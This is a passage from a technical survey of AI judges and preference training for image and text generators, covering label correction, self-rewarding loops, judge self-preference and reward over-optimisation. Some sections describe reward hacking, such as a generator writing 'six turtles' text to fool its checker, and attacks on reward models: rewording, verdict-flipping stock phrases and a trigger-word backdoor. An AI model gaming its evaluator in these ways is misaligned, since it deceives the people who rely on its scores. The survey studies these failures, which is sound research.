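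It is also unclear why DeDPO helped as much as it did. In a held-out sample, Qwen's labels matched people's choices on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP's matched on only about 50%, no better than guessing. Yet on FiFA-5K, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels and 21.91 with Qwen's, compared with 21.76 with human labels alone. CLIP's labels contain almost no information about people's choices, so they can't explain the improvement.

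The arithmetic of the correction makes this more puzzling. When people label a quarter of the pairs and each image is equally likely to win, the corrected estimate of a simple average is more precise than one from the human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time. At 80% agreement, 3,750 AI labels add about as much precision as 220 extra human labels, while at 50% they make the estimate less precise. The heavier weight on disputed pairs may explain the gain, because it makes each training step larger. In that case, some of the gain might also come from training harder on the human labels.

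Another test supports the same conclusion. Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of which they had flipped at random. With these labels, DeDPO scored 21.72, higher than the rival methods they tried but lower than training on the 1,250 human labels alone. They see DeDPO as a way to correct systematic errors rather than random noise, and they did find patterns in the prompts on which Qwen disagreed with people.

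### When the judge has already seen the answers

DeDPO's main theorem gives the trained model's squared error as the sum of two terms, one proportional to $1/N$ and one proportional to the fourth power of the judge's error. Halving the judge's error therefore cuts the second term to a sixteenth. The theorem applies when the judge learned from data independent of the pairs used to train the model.

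Self-training, where the model being trained also supplies the missing labels, violates this assumption. A model that has memorized the human labels will reproduce them on the checked pairs, so $z_i-\hat z_i$ is zero there and the correction disappears, while the model's errors on the unchecked pairs remain. A developer could train the judge on half of the human labels and correct it with the other half, but Pham and colleagues warn that this makes both the training and the correction worse when human labels are scarce. They prefer a pretrained vision-language model as the judge.

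The pairs that people label must also resemble the rest. If people label only pairs of landscapes, their labels don't show how the judge treats portraits. Weighting the labelled pairs can adjust for known differences from the unlabelled ones, but Pham and colleagues found little gain from it, and they usually choose the pairs for labelling at random.

Correcting the AI labels perfectly would not prevent the loss of variety described in the previous section, because it would only make them equivalent to human labels, and training on human preferences can also narrow the outputs. A human label also cannot fix a flaw that both images share, because the labeler can only say which image is better.

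### Photographs as the preferred image

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) address this limit of comparisons in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*. They show examples from Pick-a-Pic v2 in which the image that people preferred still has implausible details or unnatural colours. They therefore put a real photograph on the preferred side of each pair, so that any flaw that generators share appears only in the rejected image and no longer cancels out.

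They started with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3, a preference dataset that includes pictures from photography platforms, and built the pairs in four steps:

1. A colourfulness filter removed flat-looking photographs and left 10,475.
2. A detection model found the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an inpainting model (one that redraws part of an image) regenerated that region from the caption. The rest of the picture stayed the same.
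3. PickScore compared the photograph with the altered copy. Chen and colleagues dropped pairs with a gap of 0.02 or less, which left 4,041.
4. They kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScore.

The method needed no human labelling, and processing all the photographs took about 52 hours on a single graphics card. The inpainting model, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, was useful because it was weak and usually made the region it repainted worse. A stronger inpainting model gave similar results overall, as did generating an entirely new image from the caption, so the method doesn't depend on this way of degrading a photograph.

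Professional photographs are far from what Stable Diffusion 1.5 would generate by itself, so Chen and colleagues first trained it to move closer to them. With $\Delta$ defined as in the Diffusion-DPO loss, this first stage minimises

$$\max\big(m,\;\Delta_{\text{photo}}-\Delta_{\text{generated}}\big)$$

where the generated image comes from the current model and $m=-0.001$. The model improves on photographs relative to its own images until the difference reaches $m$, after which that example has no further effect. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point. The second stage is Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs, with the model from the first stage as the reference.

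Most of the benefit came from the first stage. PickScore rose from 20.65 to 20.87 with the first stage alone, to 20.74 with the second alone, and to 21.04 with both.

### It may matter more that people chose the images than that they are real

The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 is another reward model for images, and DeQA estimates technical image quality. Higher is better on all four measures.

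| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| two stages, photographs without selection | 20.88 | 0.22 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
| two stages, 512 selected photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| two stages, generated images from Pick-a-Pic v2 | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
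| two stages, popular generated images from Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The model trained on 512 photographs equalled or beat one trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer and larger model. Its DeQA score was 4.09 before this training, 3.96 after training on the human-labelled pairs, and 4.26 after training on photographs. Using more than 512 photographs brought little gain.

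PickScore is weak evidence here because it was also used to select the photographs, and that selection accounts for most of the difference between 20.88 and 21.04. HPSv3 shows large gains but has a similar problem, since it comes from the same project as the photographs. DeQA was not used in the selection, and its scores improved even with unselected photographs.

A small user study supports the automatic scores. Eighteen people compared images for 60 prompts, and for most prompts a majority preferred the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on photographs, both to the original model and to the one trained with Diffusion-DPO. The photograph-trained model also did better on anime, winning 11 of 15 prompts against the original and 9 of 15 against Diffusion-DPO, although the second result is close to an even split.

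The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that real images are what matters. Civitai is a website where people share generated images, and Chen and colleagues used ones that had attracted a lot of engagement. With the same two-stage method, these did better than the photographs on all six measures in the study. The reward models learned from people's choices among generated images, so they may favour that style. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the anchor works because people selected the images, whether a camera or a model made them. The images from Pick-a-Pic, where people chose between whatever two images a model had generated, raised the preference scores but not DeQA.

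A few hundred admired photographs are also a poor sample of photographs in general. Colourfulness and PickScore narrowed the set further. The measures in the table score images one at a time, so they don't show whether the model can still make the full range of pictures it could before. Chen and colleagues say that the quality and diversity of the reference images matter and that better ways of choosing them are needed. They present the method as an addition to human judgment, not a replacement.

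### When some of the people choosing are hostile

Both methods rely on trustworthy people, either as labellers or as the source of admired images. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a selection loop in which some of the people choosing want to spoil the model, for example because they work for a competitor. A share $\phi$ of the choices follows a hostile reward, and the rest follow the users' real preferences. With many candidates, the update has the same form as the one Falahati and colleagues use for two groups with different tastes, so sabotage and a sincere minority taste have the same mathematical description. Wei and Zhang warn that filtering out unusual choices could also remove the real preferences of minority groups.

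Their theorem shows that the users' average reward still rises each round if the hostile reward and the real one tend to favour the same outputs. This improvement is no longer guaranteed if the hostile reward favours what users dislike.

In the main experiment, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced 50,000 images per round and retrained on 25,000 of them. Simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and trucks last. When all the labels were honest, airplanes became increasingly common, but when 20% were hostile, the output shifted to horses, ships and other classes near the bottom of the ranking. Random errors in 20% of the labels did less damage, although the outcome varied a lot between runs.

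A fifth of the labels could have this much influence partly because the pipeline trained one reward model on all the labels, honest and hostile, and then used it to select every training image. The theorem describes a milder case, in which hostile users make only their own share of the selections. Individual images did not become noticeably worse, so inspecting them one by one would have given little warning.

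Wei and Zhang then added real photographs to each round's training data in several proportions. The class shares moved back towards those of CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, but not towards what the users wanted. The half-original portrait example shows why. Honest selection raised the share of golden lighting from 20% to 37%. If selection instead favours other lighting by two to one, that share settles at about 14%. The original data keeps it from falling to zero, but users still get less golden lighting than before training began.

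The theory assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model, and the experiments used small images and artificial preferences with a simple order. But the limitation doesn't depend on these details, because the original data contains only the information about what users want that it started with. A trustworthy set of human labels adds to that information, which is a reason to protect the labels used for correction more carefully than the rest.

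### Two models that learn from each other

Honest selection can also go wrong if another model's outputs enter the training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies two models that retrain in every round on a mixture of real data, unselected generated data and outputs that users selected. Some of the generated data comes from the other model. The paper defines a model's alignment as the average reward its users would give its outputs, and examines how alignment changes when selected outputs make up more of the training data.

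In a CIFAR-10 experiment, researchers trained two models, each on half real photographs and half selected outputs. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 that the warm model used in each round, which raised the share of selected outputs in its data to 60%. This increased the warm model's reward as long as no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model. It lowered the reward in the setting where the warm model took a larger share from the cool model and the cool model took little from it, because many of the extra images reflected the other users' taste.

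Changing the selection for one model also affected the other. When all of the cool model's generated data came from the warm model, more selection for the warm model tended to lower the cool model's reward. When each model depended heavily on the other, both ended with low rewards and additional selection had little effect. Real photographs made up 40% to 50% of the data in these tests. Training could stabilize with that much real data, but the photographs did not determine whose preferences prevailed.

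The theory also describes a less obvious way that selection can do harm, even when the added data's direct effect is good. Suppose extra selection makes a caption model's output one unit more accurate but one unit less detailed. An image model trains on the captions and loses detail as well. If the caption model then trains on descriptions of those images and loses 1.5 units of accuracy as a result, its net change in accuracy is $1-1.5=-0.5$, because the indirect loss through the image model is larger than the direct gain.

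The paper's own example, a two-dimensional text and image system, also ends with a change of −0.5. Its numbers are less convincing than the mechanism, because the models are so strongly connected that repeated retraining would move them away from the supposed end point. One of the feedback factors is about −1.64, so a small deviation grows with each cycle. A larger simulation in the paper gives better support. More selection for one model improved both models' alignment when the connection was weak, but when it was strong, the first model still improved and the second got worse.

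### When tastes follow the model

All these results assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the model changes, but users may come to like what they often see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* covers this case. With only synthetic data, an early favourite can become permanent, because its popularity makes users favour it and their choices make it more popular. Adding enough reference data from outside the loop leaves a single stable outcome, regardless of the starting point.

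A small calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Two styles each make up half of the reference data. Users like them equally when both are equally common, but if one style filled everything they saw, they would give it twice the weight of the other. Let $s$ be the share of the first style and $2^{2s-1}$ its weight relative to the second. With many candidates and a share $\alpha$ of reference data, the next round's share is

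$$\alpha\times\tfrac12+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{s\,2^{2s-1}}{s\,2^{2s-1}+(1-s)}$$

Without reference data, a style that starts at 51% eventually replaces the other completely. With 10% reference data, the style that starts ahead settles at 89%, so chance at the start still determines which one dominates. With more than about 26% reference data, both styles return to 50% from any starting point that includes both. If familiarity can make users prefer a style by four to one instead of two to one, the threshold rises to about 41%.

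Near the threshold, a few more points of reference data can make a large difference. The calculation also shows a problem with human labels. If the people who check an AI judge have been using the model for a year, their judgments may already have shifted with it. Correcting the judge with their labels would then bring it closer to current preferences that the model helped form. Measuring that shift would require labels collected earlier or from people who don't use the model.

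### How much real data is enough

The conditions on real data in these papers guarantee different things. Ferbach and colleagues' condition limits how much more common an output can become, while Zhao, Fu and Pham's result guarantees only that the loop settles. Neither accounts for changing tastes, and when tastes change, a small share of real data can leave several outcomes possible. Thresholds from one setting therefore don't carry over to another.

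*When and How Human Curation Backfires* proves that its two-model system has a single stable point, and that training reaches it, if the real share of each model's data exceeds some threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. A related theorem shows how demanding such guarantees can be. It uses the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which says how far the training distribution moves when the models' parameters change by one unit. For two models with the same constants, the condition reduces to

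$$\frac{L}{\gamma}\,\varepsilon<\frac14$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The ratio $L/\gamma$ is at least 1. Real data lowers $\varepsilon$ because it doesn't move with the models. If the purely synthetic distribution had a sensitivity of 1, the condition would require more than 75% real data when $L/\gamma=1$ and more than 97.5% when $L/\gamma=10$. These shares are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, since the CIFAR-10 models settled with 40% to 50%. Neural networks generally don't have the minimum curvature that the theorem assumes, so a developer can't simply measure the constants and read off the answer.

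A high share of real data also has a drawback. The paper shows that, above the threshold, a model's alignment differs from that of a model trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share. This limits the benefit of good selection as well as the damage from bad selection. If the aim is to make a chatbot more helpful than the text it learned from, keeping it close to that text partly works against that aim.

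None of these papers specifies what share of a large production model's training data must be real. The loops they analyse train by imitation, where every example is either real or generated, so the share is easy to define. It is harder to define in preference training, where a pair may combine a real photograph with an automatically damaged copy, as in Chen and colleagues' data, or two generated images with a human verdict, as in the labelled part of Pham and colleagues' data. Calling both pairs "half real" would hide the fact that the photograph grounds training in what good outputs look like and the verdict grounds it in what people prefer. A developer would need to set the amount of each separately.

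## Does the judge know anything the generator does not?

In a loop without human verdicts or new photographs, only the judge can add information the generator lacks. A judge trained on the same data as the generator may share its mistakes, and its verdicts then repeat information already in the generator's probabilities. This problem is easiest to see when the same model is both generator and judge.

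### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. After training on these pairs with DPO, the new model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

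| Stage | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| example answers only | 65.1% | not reported | not reported |
| with grading examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| after one self-rewarding round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| after two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The model improved as both a writer and a judge, but most of the improvement in judging came before the loop began. The grading examples added 13.6 points of agreement with people, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3. A model had written the gradings in those examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only the ones that ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had. The examples therefore gave the judge human information from outside the loop.

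The wins are harder to interpret because GPT-4 decided them and the answers more than doubled in length. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the loop may have rewarded length along with quality. In a blind check on 50 prompts, human raters also preferred the later models, but the raters were the paper's authors. Yuan and colleagues list the growth in length and possible exploitation of the judge as open questions.

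Mathematics improved less than most other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. Steps may be easier to check, but the model is still judging its own output.

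### Softer labels when successive rankings disagree

In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), researchers tried self-rewarding on much smaller models, versions of Llama-3 and Llama-2 with about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size grade poorly when prompted, so the researchers scored answers with the log-ratio from DPO, using the starting model as the reference:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

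In the plain version of the loop, the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers form a pair. The loop gives every pair a firm label, even if both answers are equally good.

CREAM ranks the five answers a second time with the previous round's model. Five answers form ten pairs, and if both models put seven of those pairs in the same order, the consistency rate is 0.7. The average over all prompts, $C$, then enters the loss:

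$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+\succ y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-\succ y^+)$$

Here $y^+$ is the top-ranked answer and $y^-$ the bottom-ranked one, so the second term trains on the same pair with its label reversed. The loss is lowest when the model's probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ equals $C$. If $C=0.73$, the quantity inside DPO's $\sigma$ settles at about 1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing it. If $C=0.5$, training pushes the model to treat the two answers as equal. Because $C$ is the same for every pair in a round, CREAM softens clear-cut labels as much as doubtful ones.

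Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning. They also tried an external judge, which combined a separately trained reward model with the correct answers to the training questions.

| Training | GSM8K, Llama-3 | Average of five tests, Llama-3 | Average of five tests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 78.39 | 80.24 | 49.35 |
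| plain self-rewarding, one round | 78.01 | 80.99 | 48.00 |
| plain self-rewarding, two rounds | 77.48 | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| CREAM, one round | 81.04 | 81.72 | 48.83 |
| CREAM, two rounds | 81.73 | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| external judge, one round | 80.82 | 83.09 | 58.86 |
| external judge, two rounds | 76.04 | 82.12 | 59.35 |

CREAM did better than the external judge with Llama-3, but with Llama-2 it added about one point while the external judge added ten. Llama-2, the weaker model, apparently couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones well enough for a comparison with its earlier version to help much. Llama-3 lost almost five points on GSM8K in its second round with the external judge, so even a good judge did not guarantee steady progress.

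Much of CREAM's benefit comes from softening labels, even by a fixed amount. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured consistency rate with a hand-picked constant, Llama-2 still reached 49.95 after two rounds, almost ten points above plain self-rewarding. Measuring the rate mattered more for Llama-3, where it raised the average from 81.29 to 83.37.

Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. By the second round, CREAM's rankings matched those of the previous model on 92% of answer pairs, but its ranking accuracy did not exceed 70%. A model can repeat the same mistake in every round, and CREAM would treat it as reliable. The method limits the damage from unstable labels but adds no information about which answer is right.

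### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how such loops can succeed without outside feedback. It analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the answer's log-probability, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Unlike CREAM's score, this reward doesn't subtract the starting model's log-probability, so the most probable answer always gets the highest reward.

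Putting this reward into the ideal solution of penalised training, with penalty weight $\beta$, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. With $\beta=0.1$, it reaches 99% after one round. If the right answer had started at 60%, its share would have grown in the same way.

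The main theorem concerns the probability that the final model gives to its own favourite answer. For a random prompt $x$, after $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, it states that

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

In this formula, $y_T^*$ is the final model's most probable answer, and $\delta$ sets how close to 1 its probability must be. The number $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. Across all models in the process, $c$ is the smallest probability given to a model's most probable answer, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a model's most probable and second most probable answers. The sign $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Because $q$ is below 1, the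 term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the spread of the starting model's probability eventually has little effect.

This theorem doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a model that answers every question wrongly with complete certainty would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and describe the later rounds as efficient statistical learning, but the theorem measures the model's confidence in its own top answer in every round. They also present the result as a safeguard against model collapse, although other researchers would count the loss of variety from concentrating nearly all probability on one answer as collapse.

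More confidence can still raise accuracy. If a model's most probable answer is right on 70% of problems and a random sample is right on 55%, sharpening can raise the samples' accuracy to 70%, but no higher, because the ideal update never changes the order of the answers. A developer could get the same 70% without training by always using the most probable answer. On Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue task, choosing answers by the model's own probabilities brought no gain.

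The guarantee is also weak for long texts. If each of an answer's 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 38,000, and $c$ can be no larger than that. With $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 19 before any hidden constants, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theory fits short answers much better, such as the final number in a maths problem.

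### When the judge is related to the generator

Developers often avoid self-judgment by using a second model as the judge, but the two models may have a common origin. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested how much this matters when a related judge evaluates the finished model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students.

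Their preference leakage score is based on the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both judges. It was 23.6% for Mistral-7B students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, and closer relationships generally produced higher scores.

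| Relationship between the model that wrote the data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| same model | 23.6% |
| data writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| data writer had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| same family and series | 8.9% |
| same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score compares judges with each other, so it can't show which one is right. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero with both student models tested. That may mean neither judge was biased, or that both had the same bias.

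Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from preference pairs with DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method. But the DPO students also had less style to copy, because they learned from the large models' verdicts on pairs of answers rather than from their writing. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who collects verdicts from one model and then uses the same model to evaluate the student should expect a somewhat inflated score.

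The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Style accounted for part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits lowered it to 9.8%.

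Asking a judge to be fair didn't help. In a separate test against human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than it did their rivals. The gap was 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and 18.3 with one. Calibrating the judge's scores on held-out data cut the gap to 7.3.

### Self-preference or difficulty with the question

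It is hard to establish that judges unfairly favour their own answers, because a strong model's answers are often better and it should often prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared each judge's verdicts with those of three independent models. It reports that a judge's self-preference depends partly on the style of the answers and on the data used in the judge's later training.

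This comparison leaves another explanation open. A model that gave a poor answer may simply find the question hard, and might vote almost at random on any two answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge supports the replacement just as strongly, its original vote wasn't self-preference. In symbols, they measured

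$$\text{excess}=P_J(a\succ b\mid x)-P_J(a'\succ b\mid x)$$

where $P_J$ is the probability of such a vote by judge $J$ on question $x$, $a$ is the judge's own answer, $a'$ is the replacement and $b$ is the better answer that both compete with. The table shows some of their results on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using data from *Beyond the Surface*.

| Judge | Support for its own inferior answer | Excess over a replacement |
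|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model judged answers at close to chance and showed no particular preference for its own. The largest one made fewer mistakes, but self-preference accounted for more than half of its support for its own inferior answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, about half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but the abstract uses that figure for a different quantity, so the individual results are more reliable.

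Other recent results conflict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate their own and each other's selections. It found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections far above the rest, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too.

In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on answers to medical questions. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave that answer, and estimated advantages between 0.32 and 2.94. The two GPT judges had the largest advantages, although their answers placed second and fourth overall. One possible reason for the conflict is that a model's selections carry less of its style than the answers it writes.

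Uncertainty is a problem for preference data even without self-preference, because it makes the judge's verdicts unreliable on hard questions, where the generator most needs correction. These random errors may partly cancel over a large dataset, whereas self-preference pushes many labels in the same direction.

### Familiar text and answer order

Avoiding self-judgment doesn't remove a judge's preference for other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four open model families. No judge saw its own outputs. They kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Answers from a Qwen model received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

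A simpler comparison would have been misleading. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than answers from other families, but this was partly because the Qwen answers were better. The Yi judge looked unbiased by the same measure because the Yi answers were weak, which masked its preference for them. On a smaller set of pairs with human labels, accounting for people's choices did not reduce the family effect, although the annotators often disagreed.

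The effect seems to be related to how predictable the text is to a judge. On average, each token of an answer was about twice as probable under a judge from the same family as under a judge from another. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the effect. If predictability influences these verdicts, a related judge partly behaves like the model in Fu and colleagues' theory, rewarding text that is already likely under the generator.

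The order of the answers caused a larger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, 55.4% of the verdicts switched to the other answer, and for Gemma the rate was 78.8%. Chance alone can't easily explain these rates, because a judge that chooses one answer with probability $p$, regardless of order, reverses itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. The judges must often have chosen an answer because of its position.

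Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes this bias, but any pair whose verdict reverses with the order becomes a tie. In this panel, that would leave more than half of the comparisons without a usable preference. Judges differ greatly in how much order affects them, and the one that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' pairs was too consistent across shuffled orders to have relied mainly on position.

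### When training finds the judge's mistakes

A separately trained judge may have information that the generator lacks, but it also makes its own mistakes, and training tends to favour outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. The result is over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell.

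They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. When they chose the best of $n$ answers, the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

and with reinforcement learning it followed $R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, so a judge with a smaller $b$ can withstand more optimisation. Larger reward models and more training labels both helped.

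Even a very accurate judge can fail in this way. Suppose a judge ranks sound answers perfectly but scores any answer with a certain flaw above all of them, and 1% of answers have that flaw. The judge will be right on 98% of random pairs, because only 2% of them contain one flawed and one sound answer. But if it picks the best of four answers, 3.9% of the winners will be flawed, and if it picks the best of 100, 63% will be. If each new model imitates the best-of-four winners, 92% of the output will be flawed after four rounds.

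DPO can be over-optimised even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality for DPO and two related methods on a summarisation task. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first pass through the data. The preference pairs define a reward indirectly, and training can exploit errors in that reward on outputs the pairs don't cover.

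### Verdicts that change with the wording

Such errors can be easy to find. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) described three ways to reverse a reward model's verdict while trying to keep the meaning of the answers the same. The experiments covered four reward models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, and began with pairs that the models had judged correctly.

The first technique located the words that most affected each score and had GPT-4o replace them with equivalent wording, repeating this until the reward model's preference reversed. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model at first preferred a reply that suggested deep breathing to one that welcomed the user's enjoyment of alcohol. After the rewording, it preferred the second reply.

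The second technique added a stock phrase to each answer. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, a reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 to July 4. Researchers then labeled the correct answer with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the wrong one with a statement that it was helpful and safe, and the model preferred the wrong answer. The third technique used a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned during training, so that a single trigger word in the prompt was enough to reverse its preference.

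These results show that reversals exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary data, because the altered test set contains only successful reversals. The claim that the meaning stayed the same is also debatable. A warning that an answer may be misleading gives a reader some reason to trust the answer less, and the reworded advice about alcohol sounds more casual than the original. The concern about optimisation still stands, because a generator that produces thousands of answers for a judge to rank also searches through different wordings.

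*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which covers only text, found that detecting the altered pairs was easier than repairing the verdicts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. For one Skywork model, a classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from unaltered ones with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. A learned correction then restored 81.3% of the verdicts reversed by stock phrases, but only 20.5% of those reversed by rewording.

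### What image generators learn from their judges

When an image generator exploits its judge, the exploit is often visible in the images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used the vision-language model LLaVA to check whether pictures showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles below lettering that looked roughly like "six turtles", and LLaVA accepted the text as evidence.

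Reward models trained on people's choices also introduce flaws into the generator's output. Xue, Wu and colleagues report in *DanceGRPO* (2025) that training only on a version of HPSv2 gave images an unnatural, oily look. Adding a score for how well the image matched the prompt made this less pronounced. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on PickScore without a penalty for moving away from the original model made different random starting points produce nearly identical pictures. The penalty largely prevented this.

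These three projects used reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly against the judge than a single round of DPO on fixed pairs does. But a model trained on fixed pairs can also learn the judge's peculiarities. Zhao and colleagues found that training on ImageReward's labels raised ImageReward scores at the expense of PickScore and HPSv2 scores.

Image judges can be related to generators too, even when different organisations built them. PickScore and HPSv2 are both adapted from versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained largely on the same collection. The judges' later training on human choices adds information that the generator didn't have, but all three models may have learned little about subjects that are rare in LAION. Preference leakage between text models suggests that developers should test for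 effects of this overlap, though the effect may not be the same size in image models.

### How to tell whether a judge adds information

Agreement with people is not enough, because a judge could reach a respectable rate just by favouring answers that the generator already finds more probable. What matters is whether its verdict improves a prediction based on the generator alone. Let $z$ be a trusted label for a pair, $v$ the judge's verdict, and $g$ the generator's own preference together with simple features such as length. For a given prompt and pair of answers, the judge adds information if

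$$P(z\mid v,g)\neq P(z\mid g)$$

The most revealing pairs are those on which the judge and the generator disagree. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs and prefer the generator's more probable answer in 580 of them. The judge prefers the less probable answer in 300 pairs. If people agree with the judge in 210 of those 300, replacing the generator's ranking with the judge's raises accuracy from 58% to 70%. If they agree in only 150, accuracy stays at 58%, so the judge's ranking is no more accurate than the generator's. With 300 disagreements, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so telling these cases apart doesn't require a large labeled dataset.

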